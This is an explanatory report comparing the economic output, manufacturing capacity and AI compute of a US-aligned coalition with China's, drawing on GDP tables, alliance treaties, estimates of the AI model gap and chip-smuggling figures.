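# Combined economic and compute weight of US-aligned states against China

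## The coalition, its members and what is being compared

The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and the countries of Europe together have a larger economy than China, spend more on defence and host most of the world's computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). No common government, military command or single treaty unites them. In *Balancing a Bigger China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Rush Doshi argues that the United States can no longer match China alone and has to pool its capacity with partners. Doshi and the former US Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell call that pooled capacity "allied scale".

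AI complicates the argument because a country might gain a powerful tool without being the larger side. If China's best AI systems were clearly more capable than anyone else's for some months or years, states that together outweigh China might keep refusing its demands and catch up later, or they might split and each make its own terms with Beijing. As of December 2026 this case is hypothetical, since the strongest models are American.

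Much of the comparison depends on compute, the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Developers need it both to build a model and to serve the people and agencies that use it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a leading American developer, ranks compute above talent, data and algorithms, on the grounds that those inputs count for little when chips are short. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, so its forecasts should be treated with some caution, but few people in the industry dispute that compute matters this much.

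### The members and their ties to Washington

The coalition consists of the United States, Japan, South Korea, Europe (the European Union and the United Kingdom), Australia and India. No organisation has exactly these members. AUKUS (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States), the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) and Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains, each include some of them.

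| State or group | Legal tie to Washington | In the coalition | On Doshi's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | NATO, for 23 of 27 member states | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | NATO | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Defence treaty of 1960 | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Defence treaty of 1953 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | ANZUS treaty of 1951 | Yes | Yes |
| India | Defence partnership, no commitment to fight | Yes | Yes |
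| Canada | NATO | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | ANZUS, but Washington suspended its obligations in 1986 | No | Yes |
| Mexico | Trade agreement, no defence treaty | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No formal recognition; US law provides for arms sales | No | Yes |

The obligations these ties create vary considerably. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one NATO member as an attack on all, though each member chooses its own response. Article 6 limits this commitment to Europe, Turkey, North America and the North Atlantic area, so a war confined to the western Pacific would not oblige any European government to fight. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not in NATO.

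Japan, South Korea and Australia each have their own defence treaty with the United States, so an attack on Japan creates a duty for the United States but not for South Korea or Australia. India has no such treaty. The United States named it a "Major Defense Partner" in 2016, a status that eases arms sales and technology transfers but commits neither country to defend the other. The United States has not recognised Taiwan's government since 1979, and the Taiwan Relations Act of that year provides for the sale of defensive weapons without promising that American forces would defend the island.

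All of these promises concern armed attack. If Beijing cut off a mineral that a member's factories need, or closed its market to a member's exports, no defence treaty would require the others to respond. Doshi proposes an "economic Article 5", a clause that does not currently exist, under which members would respond together when China coerces one of them.

The choice of members affects the comparison more on some measures than on others. By Doshi's figures, China's economy is 25 to 30 percent larger than the American one at purchasing power parity (PPP), a conversion that equalises prices between countries. US output is therefore a little under 0.8 times China's. The combined output of all the countries on Doshi's list is more than twice China's, so the partners contribute at least 1.2 times China's output. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and Taiwan account for a modest part of this. India,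 the member with the weakest tie to Washington, has a larger economy at PPP than those four combined, so excluding it would lower the total more than excluding all of them.

Taiwan adds little to the coalition's economic output but a great deal to its technology, because Taiwanese factories make the most advanced AI processors that American firms design. Including Taiwan makes the coalition look nearly self-sufficient in those processors, but China could cut off the supply by blockade or invasion, and no member has a treaty duty to defend Taiwan. Leaving Taiwan out of the basic total and adding it explicitly where it matters makes this risk clear.

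### How far Chinese models trail American ones

In the latest measurement, Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, or about three months, behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. The lag is the number of days between the date a leading model first reached the new model's test score and the date the new model reached it. Raschka compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones. The figure can still be used to compare China with the United States because Kimi comes from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI and the proprietary frontier is American. It would overstate the gap if a Chinese firm had a better model that it kept closed, and Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

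Other estimates of the lag from 2026 are mostly longer. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese model, released in June, as roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the top of its index over that period was American. The trend in open models suggests a smaller gap. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute put their lag at six to ten months at the start of 2025 and later at four to seven.

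Observers disagree even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Days before Raschka's count, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests contain. In CAISI's results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on a set of competition problems in school mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Good models all score near the maximum on easy tests, so these tests show little difference between them. Published tests may also overstate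 the ability of a model whose developer has trained it on similar questions, which is harder to do with a private test.

Business Today (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap "has effectively closed". The Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. The claim calls for caution because a small difference in score can reflect several months of work, or a large difference on harder tasks.

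Something similar happened with Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking of text models. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to break a web browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so about 20 times. These results are preliminary and cover a single field, though one in which a lead would matter a great deal to a government under pressure.

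None of the counts includes models that companies have built but not released. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, raised this point in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* and said the true gap may be widening because American firms hold back so many models. Three months is therefore best read as the low end of the range and about eight months as the high end.

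### Why a Chinese lead is still worth examining

A lead of three to eight months is real but short, and it depends on American laboratories continuing at full speed. Some people in the field want them to slow down so that safety research can keep up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, favour such a slowdown among American companies even without a deal with China, and ask what would then happen to the gap. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. Copying can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. To take a clear and lasting lead, China would probably need much stronger homegrown capability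 than it has now.

Compute is the main reason to doubt that this will happen soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Even Anthropic, which has an interest in raising alarm, is ambivalent about how far China might get. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Washington leaves the gaps in its export controls open. One passage describes Chinese firms as "even overtaking America", while another describes them only as competitive near the frontier.

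Forecasts by others vary. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now works for the Chinese company Tencent, said that a Chinese firm could be the world's leading AI company within three to five years, according to Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions*. The security firm Recorded Future, in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), thought a lasting Chinese lead by 2030 unlikely, but allowed that Chinese systems might do better at times and in certain sectors. A year and a half later, the second part of that forecast has held up well. A temporary or partial Chinese lead deserves the most attention.

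China could also gain an advantage without having the best model. Brookings describes national programmes that push AI into Chinese factories, hospitals and government services, and the armed forces' long-standing effort to use it. A slightly weaker model in wide use may do more for a country than a better one that few of its institutions use. This would put some of the same pressure on the coalition as a Chinese lead, though it would not strictly be one.

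The coalition also has a practical reason to prepare early. Governments take years to negotiate an alliance, build a chip factory or order a submarine, while the measured gap between US and Chinese models can change by several months within one year. A coalition that waited until China was ahead would still be preparing during most of the period when it needed to be ready.

### Three ways to add up what members contribute

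When a rival grows stronger, a government can balance, hedge or free-ride. Balancing means building up arms or alliances to check a stronger or more threatening state. Hedging means keeping ties with both rivals to avoid depending on either. India is a common example because it belongs to the Quad with the United States and to BRICS with China. Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good, such as deterrence, while leaving others to pay for it.

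The temptation to free-ride depends on how members' contributions combine. Economists long assumed that they simply add up. In a 1983 paper on public goods, which everyone in a group enjoys no matter who pays, Jack Hirshleifer worked out two other possibilities, the weakest link and the best shot. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to that paper, uses X for the amount of the good available to everyone and xᵢ for the contribution of member i.

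When members pool money, the total is the sum of their contributions, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. If three members put $500 billion, $60 billion and $40 billion into a common effort, they have $600 billion. If the smallest contributor leaves, the other two still have $560 billion.

Under the **weakest-link** rule, X equals the smallest xᵢ. A supply chain comes close to this. Suppose one member's printing machines are enough for 10 million AI processors a year, a second member's factories for 8 million, and a third member's memory chips for 4 million. The coalition can then make 4 million processors a year. Doubling the factories would add nothing, and if the memory maker left and nobody could replace it, output would fall to zero.

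In the **best-shot** case, the coalition's capability X equals the largest of its members' capabilities xᵢ. A frontier AI model is the natural example. If the best models of three members score 90, 60 and 55 on some test, the coalition has a model that scores 90, provided its owner shares it. The coalition would still be behind a Chinese model that scored 95, however large the sum of its members' efforts.

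Hirshleifer showed that free-riding causes a smaller shortfall under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and a larger one under the best-shot rule. In the processor example, a memory maker that cuts its output by a million leaves everyone, itself included, with a million fewer processors, and no partner can make up the difference. With models, by contrast, the member at 60 could spend heavily to reach 85 and the coalition would still have 90, so that member has little reason to spend the money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the idea on players who chose their contributions in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the predicted order.

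Players in an experiment, however, have no outside power offering them better terms to leave, which is a serious difference from a coalition under Chinese pressure. In a weakest-link chain, each member has little reason to free-ride but holds something close to a veto, so Beijing would need to win over only one government to stop the whole chain. With a best-shot good, losing a minor partner does no direct harm, and the outcome depends on the member with the best model, currently the United States, and on its willingness to share. If China moved ahead, the coalition's greater combined weight would help it catch up only to the extent that members could pool their money, chips and electricity to build one better model, instead of several that all fell short.

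## Economic output and industrial capacity

The coalition's economy is 3.4 times the size of China's at market exchange rates and 2.3 times its size at purchasing power parity (PPP). Both ratios come from adding up the International Monetary Fund's country estimates for 2026, which accompany the October edition of its *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

| Economy | Nominal GDP ($ trillion) | Multiple of China's | GDP at PPP ($ trillion) | Multiple of China's |
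|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.64 | 1.51 | 32.64 | 0.73 |
| European Union | 22.81 | 1.06 | 30.93 | 0.69 |
| Japan | 4.34 | 0.20 | 7.32 | 0.16 |
| United Kingdom | 4.27 | 0.20 | 4.78 | 0.11 |
| India | 4.06 | 0.19 | 19.19 | 0.43 |
| South Korea | 2.25 | 0.10 | 3.63 | 0.08 |
| Australia | 2.11 | 0.10 | 2.11 | 0.05 |
| **Coalition** | **72.48** | **3.36** | **100.60** | **2.26** |
| Coalition without the United States | 39.83 | 1.85 | 67.96 | 1.53 |
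| Coalition without India | 68.42 | 3.18 | 81.41 | 1.83 |
| **China** | **21.55** | **1.00** | **44.55** | **1.00** |

Japan, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Australia together produce about four-fifths as much as China, both at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP). The coalition's lead therefore depends on the United States and the European Union, whose 27 member governments tax and spend separately. India supplies 6 percent of the coalition's output at market exchange rates but 19 percent at PPP. Without India, the coalition's output at PPP would fall from 2.3 to 1.8 times China's.

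### Why China is both smaller and larger than the United States

Chinese output this year is 66 percent of American output at market exchange rates and 136 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP). The difference comes entirely from prices. Suppose a Chinese firm charges 140,000 yuan, or $20,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, to build a wall for which an American firm would charge $40,000. Nominal GDP counts the Chinese wall as $20,000 of output, while GDP at PPP counts it as $40,000 because the two walls are the same. Across the whole economy, the IMF figures imply that a dollar changed into local currency buys about twice as much in China as in the United States, almost five times as much in India, and about the same in Australia.

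Doshi estimates that China's economy is 25 to 30 percent larger than the US economy at PPP, which is lower than the 36 percent in these figures. *Underestimating China* (Campbell and Doshi, 2025), the essay that set out the idea of allied scale, used the World Bank's method to estimate roughly $30 trillion for China and $24 trillion for the United States. More recent World Bank data put the gap at 34 percent. Statisticians derive PPP rates from price surveys repeated only every few years, so differences of several points between sources are normal, but Doshi's range now looks a little low.

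Which measure to use depends on what a country is buying. A country pays world prices for imports such as oil, chips and the chipmaking machines sold by the Dutch firm ASML, so nominal GDP better indicates how much of them it can afford. It pays domestic prices for its own soldiers, engineers and domestic steel, so GDP at PPP is the better guide for those purchases. Doshi told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that PPP is the better measure of strategic advantage because governments buy weapons, infrastructure and labour at local prices.

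This is broadly right, but a PPP rate is an average over everything an economy produces, including rents and haircuts, and cheap haircuts in China are weak evidence of what a Chinese missile costs. PPP rates also handle quality badly, since two fighter aircraft are never equivalent goods, as two walls might be. In an AI data centre, the processors are the largest cost and sell at world prices, while local firms supply the building and the electricity. Nominal GDP therefore matters more for AI than for shipbuilding, although export controls prevent Chinese firms from legally buying the best American processors at any price.

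Nominal figures also have a weakness, because they move with the exchange rate. If the yuan lost 15 percent of its value against the dollar, China's economy would look 15 percent smaller even if its output did not change. Japan is a current example. *IMF：日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the IMF's GDP forecasts for 2027 as $4.52 trillion for India, $4.49 trillion for the United Kingdom and $4.47 trillion for Japan, which would fall from fourth in the world to sixth. Japanese commentators blame slow growth and a weak yen. Six months earlier, the IMF had expected Britain to overtake Japan in 2029. At PPP, Japan's economy is still one and a half times the size of Britain's.

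### The argument for allied scale

Campbell and Doshi build their case on five claims:

1. Once industrial states reach similar levels of productivity, the larger ones eventually outproduce and outcompete the smaller.
2. China is now larger than the United States in most of the ways that matter for great-power rivalry.
3. China's economic problems will not change this soon enough to help.
4. The United States and its partners are together much larger than China.
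5. Their combined size counts for little unless they coordinate it.

They conclude that Washington should stop treating its allies mainly as countries to protect and instead build ships, chips and weapons with them, share more of its military technology, and adopt common tariffs and regulations against China's surplus production.

Campbell and Doshi's main evidence that larger countries win in the end is Britain, which industrialised first and dominated much larger countries until its methods spread. They write that between 1870 and 1910 British steel output doubled to 6.5 million tons, while German output grew fivefold to 12 million and American output sixfold to 23 million. Britain's share of world manufacturing fell by half. They distinguish size from "scale", the ability to turn size into efficiency and productivity. This distinction helps explain how a very populous country can remain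 weak.

The paper only briefly discusses another implication of the British case. For decades, Britain, a small country with a new technology, got the better of larger countries that had not yet copied it. If China led in AI, the coalition would be in the position of those larger countries.

China has a larger manufacturing sector than the United States and a larger economy at purchasing power parity, but a smaller economy at market exchange rates. Campbell and Doshi acknowledge this but say that China is the only US rival in a century whose GDP has passed 70 percent of America's. That share has since fallen to 66 percent.

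Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale* (2026) summarises a keynote speech in which Doshi said that the US-aligned coalition has three times China's nominal GDP and one and a half times its share of world manufacturing. *America alone can't match China. With allies, it just might* (2025), a newspaper essay by Campbell and Doshi reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, puts the coalition's GDP at more than twice China's at purchasing power parity (PPP), and its share of world manufacturing at a half, compared with a third for China. The manufacturing figures agree, since a half is one and a half times a third, and the GDP multiples differ only in how they convert currencies.

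These multiples also fit the IMF's figures. Doshi's most recent list adds Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and Taiwan to the coalition, which brings the ratios to 3.6 at market exchange rates and 2.5 at PPP. The 2025 essay, which left out Britain and Taiwan, compared $60 trillion in output with China's $18 trillion, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio for the same nine economies is now 3.4. The arithmetic is sound, but a speaker can present a margin more than twice as large by choosing nominal GDP instead of manufacturing.

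The argument depends mostly on the last of the five claims, which is about coordination. Doshi conceded at Stanford that the partners' advantage is "entirely theoretical". Adding up GDP treats the coalition as if its members paid into a common fund, the simplest of the three rules Hirshleifer described, but no such fund exists. Beijing can direct state banks to lend to shipyards or battery makers, while nobody has similar control over the coalition's $72 trillion in GDP.

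Campbell and Doshi describe a discouraging precedent. Late in the nineteenth century, British writers who foresaw the problem proposed a "Greater Britain", a closer union with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and southern Africa. Governments pursued the idea late and half-heartedly, and the colonies went their own way. Campbell and Doshi present this as a warning to start earlier, but it could equally be evidence that pooling is hard even among countries that share a crown and a language.

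### Manufacturing and electricity

Part of the confusion over manufacturing comes from measuring it in two ways, gross output and value added. Suppose a mill sells $300 of steel to a parts maker, which sells $500 of parts to a carmaker, which sells the car for $1,000. Gross output is the sum of all the sales, $1,800, and counts the steel three times. Value added subtracts what each firm bought from the others and comes to $1,000. Countries with long domestic supply chains, such as China, therefore look larger in gross output.

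Tobin (2025) told a US congressional commission that China's share of world gross manufacturing output rose from about 9 percent in 2001 to 35 percent in 2020, when the United States had 12 percent, Japan 6 percent and Germany 4 percent. Campbell and Doshi's figures, about 30 percent for China and 15 percent for the United States, are closer to the usual estimates of value added. Doshi's claim that China manufactures more than the next nine countries combined seems to hold only for gross output. In value added, the United States alone has half of China's share, so the other eight countries together would need to have less than about 15 percent of the world total.

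On either count, China's share of manufacturing is far above its share of the world economy, which is 17 percent at market exchange rates and 20 percent at PPP. The countries on Doshi's list have 61 percent of world GDP but only about half of manufacturing. The coalition alone probably has slightly less than half, because Doshi's list also includes Canada, Mexico and Taiwan, which all have sizeable industries. Much of the coalition's output is services such as finance, health care and software, which a government could not readily convert into replacements for lost ships or a cut-off supply of magnets.

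Forecasts suggest the gap will widen. In their 2025 essay, Campbell and Doshi cite a United Nations projection that by 2030 China will have 45 percent of world manufacturing and the United States 11 percent. Doshi gave Schneider a figure of about 40 percent for China, so the exact number is uncertain.

The imbalance is much greater in particular products than in any total. Doshi reports that China makes 13 times as much steel as the United States, 20 times as much cement and three times as many cars. It also produces three-quarters of the world's batteries and 90 percent of its solar panels, and processes 90 percent of critical minerals. A coalition with more than twice China's GDP could still run short of an input for which China has nearly all the refineries, because spare capacity in other industries, such as insurance or car-making, cannot replace refining capacity.

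In different texts, Doshi, alone or with his co-author, puts China's shipbuilding capacity at 200, 230 or 500 times that of the United States. These figures mostly describe merchant ships, which American yards hardly build any more. Doshi told Schneider that China's capacity for warships is only about three times as large. The larger figures also leave out US allies such as Japan and South Korea, which both have large shipbuilding industries. Doshi estimates that their yards are two to three times as productive as American ones.

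Electricity follows the same pattern as manufacturing. China generates twice as much as the United States and roughly a third of the world's total. Relative to GDP, it uses three times as much electricity as the United States at market exchange rates and about one and a half times as much at PPP. Steel, cement and aluminium account for much of this. The grid can also supply data centres, which already face power shortages in parts of the United States and Europe. China plans to build more than 100 nuclear reactors over 20 years.

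Steel and energy figures can be misleading as direct measures of national power. Political scientists have long used the Composite Index of National Capability, which combines six indicators of population, industry and military strength. The index gives weight to a country's size but not to how advanced it is. Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth College reviews its record in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). The index showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology. It also showed China almost level with the United States in the 1980s, when China was still very poor.

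China differs from the Soviet Union because, by Campbell and Doshi's count, it also leads the United States in active patents and most-cited scientific papers. Speaking with Schneider, Doshi was more cautious. He allowed for some manipulation of the statistics and called the two countries about even. Even so, production totals are better evidence of how long China could sustain a war or withstand an embargo than of how advanced it is.

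### Beckley's measure and Lind's test

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, objects to totals of every kind. A country with a huge population may produce a great deal but use most of it to feed, police and care for its people, leaving little to spend on power abroad. He proposes multiplying GDP by GDP per head, so a country must be both large and rich to score well. The table applies his formula to this year's figures, with rounded populations.

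| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at PPP ($ trillion) | 32.6 | 44.6 | 19.2 |
| Population (billion) | 0.34 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| GDP per head at PPP ($) | 96,000 | 31,800 | 13,100 |
| GDP × GDP per head (United States = 100) | 100 | 45 | 8 |
| The same with nominal GDP | 100 | 11 | 0.4 |

China's GDP at PPP is 1.36 times America's and its GDP per head is 0.33 times America's, which multiply to 0.45. India falls from 59 percent of American GDP to 8 percent of the American score. Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the formula amounts to GDP squared over population, or

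score = GDP² / population.

If two countries have the same GDP, the one with half the population scores twice as high. Because the measure squares GDP, it also magnifies the effect of the choice of exchange rate. China's GDP is twice as large in PPP terms as in nominal terms, so its score is four times as large.

Beckley's measure suits single states and is a reasonable guide to how much India could contribute, but it should not be used to decide whether the other coalition members are better off with India or without it. Treated as one country, the coalition would score 2.8 times as high as China at PPP. Without India it would score 4.4 times as high, because India adds far more people than output. Taken literally, these scores mean that the coalition grows stronger when its third-largest economy at PPP leaves. Beckley's reasoning does not support that conclusion, because the needs of India's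 population are a burden on the Indian budget, not on the American or Japanese one.

Beckley concluded that China lags far behind the United States. Lind accepts the calculation, which puts China at 36 percent of the American level using 2023 data, but disputes what it means. She asks how strong past great powers were by the same measure, starting with a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree. For each decade with enough data, she divides each great power's figure by that of the leading state, which was Britain until 1890 and the United States afterwards. This gives 76 comparisons for the economic measures. She then checks whether each measure separates the great powers from other states.

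| Measure, as a percentage of the leading state's | Middle half of great powers | Median | China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at PPP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| GDP per head | 38–70 | 59 | – |

GDP and Beckley's product both pass the test. GDP per head fails because many small countries are rich and some great powers were fairly poor. Soviet GDP per head never exceeded 37 percent of the American level, yet the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons and led the world in several sciences. National averages also hide regional differences. A government needs only some advanced regions to produce advanced technology, and about 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are far above the Chinese average.

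Lind concludes that commentators who ask whether China will catch up are using the wrong benchmark. A typical great power had about a quarter of the leading state's GDP and could still fight it or compete with it for decades. China is well above that level on both valid measures.

The test may be somewhat circular, since the scholars who drew up the list probably had large economies and armies in mind. It also identifies states that can compete, not necessarily those that win, and her main example is the Soviet Union. Within those limits, her argument is persuasive and counts against complacency about the coalition's size. By her figures, Soviet GDP peaked at about 44 percent of American GDP. China's output at PPP is now 44 percent of the entire coalition's, so even if every member joined in fully, they would face a rival about as large relative to them as the Soviet Union at its peak was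 to the United States alone.

Her results also show that a large economy does not guarantee military power. In 1980 Japan scored 32 percent on Beckley's measure, higher than most great powers in history, but its military spending was 6 percent of America's. She classes only the United States and China as great powers today. Japan and Germany have large enough economies to qualify but appear unlikely to build the armed forces, and India's military spending is far below her threshold.

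### The dispute over Chinese weakness

*China's Moment of Weakness*, an article by the research firm Rhodium Group, takes nearly the opposite view from Campbell and Doshi and describes an economy in slow decay. After years of unproductive investment and trillions of dollars in bad debt, Beijing can no longer raise demand at home through its banks and its budget. Factories export what Chinese households and firms do not buy, and they do so at falling prices. In 2025 China exported $3.8 trillion of goods and ran a record trade surplus of $1.2 trillion. Rhodium attributes this export strength mainly to weakness in the domestic economy.

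By official figures, China's share of world GDP peaked at 18.5 percent in 2021 and has since fallen to 16.7 percent, while the American share rose from 24 to around 26 percent. Rhodium suspects the true Chinese share is closer to 15 percent. If so, China's nominal GDP would be about $19 trillion, and the coalition's economy would be about 3.8 times as large. Rhodium concludes that China has almost no chance of overtaking the American economy at market exchange rates, and that it will struggle to keep modernising its armed forces and to sustain innovation as its budget tightens.

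Campbell and Doshi acknowledge the slowdown but argue that a country can grow more slowly and still become more formidable. When the housing market collapsed, the state redirected credit from property to industry. Much of that money was wasted, but it also paid for factories that now undercut foreign competitors. Total debt is about 300 percent of GDP, which they consider similar to America's level, though Doshi grants that it matters who owes the money and to whom. On ageing, they point out that the number of children under 15 rose by more than 30 million between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, and that until 2050 China will have fewer dependants per worker than Japan has today. Births have fallen sharply since, but that will not reduce the number of new workers before the late 2030s.

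They also object to measuring decline in dollars. Part of the fall in China's share of world GDP since 2021 reflects a weaker yuan and a strong dollar, and it is a poor measure of how much steel or how many drones China can make. This is a fair objection to the GDP figures, but it does not answer the argument about demand, because a country that depends on foreign customers is vulnerable whichever currency is used to measure its output.

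Campbell and Doshi have the stronger case for the years in which a Chinese AI lead might occur. China keeps its factories, power stations and trained engineers even if growth falls from 5 percent to 3. A tighter budget need not reduce military or AI spending soon. Lind puts China's defence spending at 1.7 to 2 percent of GDP, against 12 to 14 percent in the Soviet Union, so Beijing could raise it substantially even in a stagnant economy. Rhodium's argument becomes stronger over a decade or two, as slow growth compounds and the population shrinks.

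Rhodium is also right that dependence on exports gives China's customers some leverage, but they would have to use it together. If only one of them closes its market, Chinese firms can sell more to the others. China reached its record surplus in a year when the United States was raising tariffs against it.

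## Who holds the AI compute

The coalition has nearly eight times as much AI compute as China, perhaps more, but almost all of it is in the United States. Governments do not publish an official count and most data-centre owners keep their numbers private, so researchers estimate the totals from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Their estimates of China's share of the world total range from 5 to 15 percent.

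### How researchers count chips

Most estimates of AI compute use H100-equivalents rather than a count of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. One unit is the rated capacity of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by their highest rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip rated 2.5 times as fast counts as 2.5 units. The rating ignores memory and the links between chips, which greatly affect performance in practice. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, rated compute worldwide grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

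The world total is the easiest figure to obtain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate manufacturers' sales. Dividing the total among countries is harder, and the result depends on whether one counts chips by where the buyer is based, where they were shipped or where they are installed.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns AI compute to whoever buys the chips. By this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

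Epoch estimated in October 2026 that the United States had 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 and China about 10 percent. The estimate is based on chip shipments. Plants in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most chips appear in trade records when they leave the island. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, adds that the American share of new compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China had 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip has a little over half the rated capacity of the average chip worldwide.

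Researchers can also look for the data centres themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of known computing clusters, found about 75 percent of their capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. Such lists are incomplete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because so little information comes out of China. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the more than 60 very large sites on a newer Epoch list, some still under construction, accounted for 27 percent of the world's deployed compute. China had three of the 60 largest sites.

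| What researchers follow | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, plus Chinese production | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Owners | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Known clusters | 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

All these shares can change quickly because the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth is steady at that rate, the last 12 months of sales make up 60 percent of all compute ever sold (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A country that received no chips for a year would lose more than half its share, and one that began buying late could build a respectable share within two years.

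### Smuggled chips

Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between 5 and 10 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered the country in breach of American export controls. Chinese companies can generally rent the same chips legally in foreign data centres, and no figure here includes those rented chips.

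The researchers estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from diversions out of the legitimate supply chain and from sales in China. On the supply side, cases from indictments and press investigations added up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected schemes, which gave a median of 530,000. On the demand side, they multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles and got 700,000.

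The detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists uncover between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with 25 percent as the middle value. This is a guess based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. An earlier estimate for the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, offers only limited confirmation because it and part of Epoch's model build on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

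Trade records offer more independent support. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, traced 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, but India belongs to the coalition whose controls the smugglers were evading.

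Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips to the chips that Chinese companies legally own would raise their share from 5 or 6 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, and Epoch's full range would put it between about 7 and 13 percent. The customs figure of 10 percent falls within that range and may include some of the smuggled chips, since Chinese importers seem to declare servers that exporters elsewhere leave out. Ten percent is therefore a reasonable working figure for the compute inside China.

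### What the other members have

The customs estimate leaves 18 percent for all countries other than the United States and China combined. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, puts Europe at roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the European Union alone below 5 percent. It estimates that all of Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

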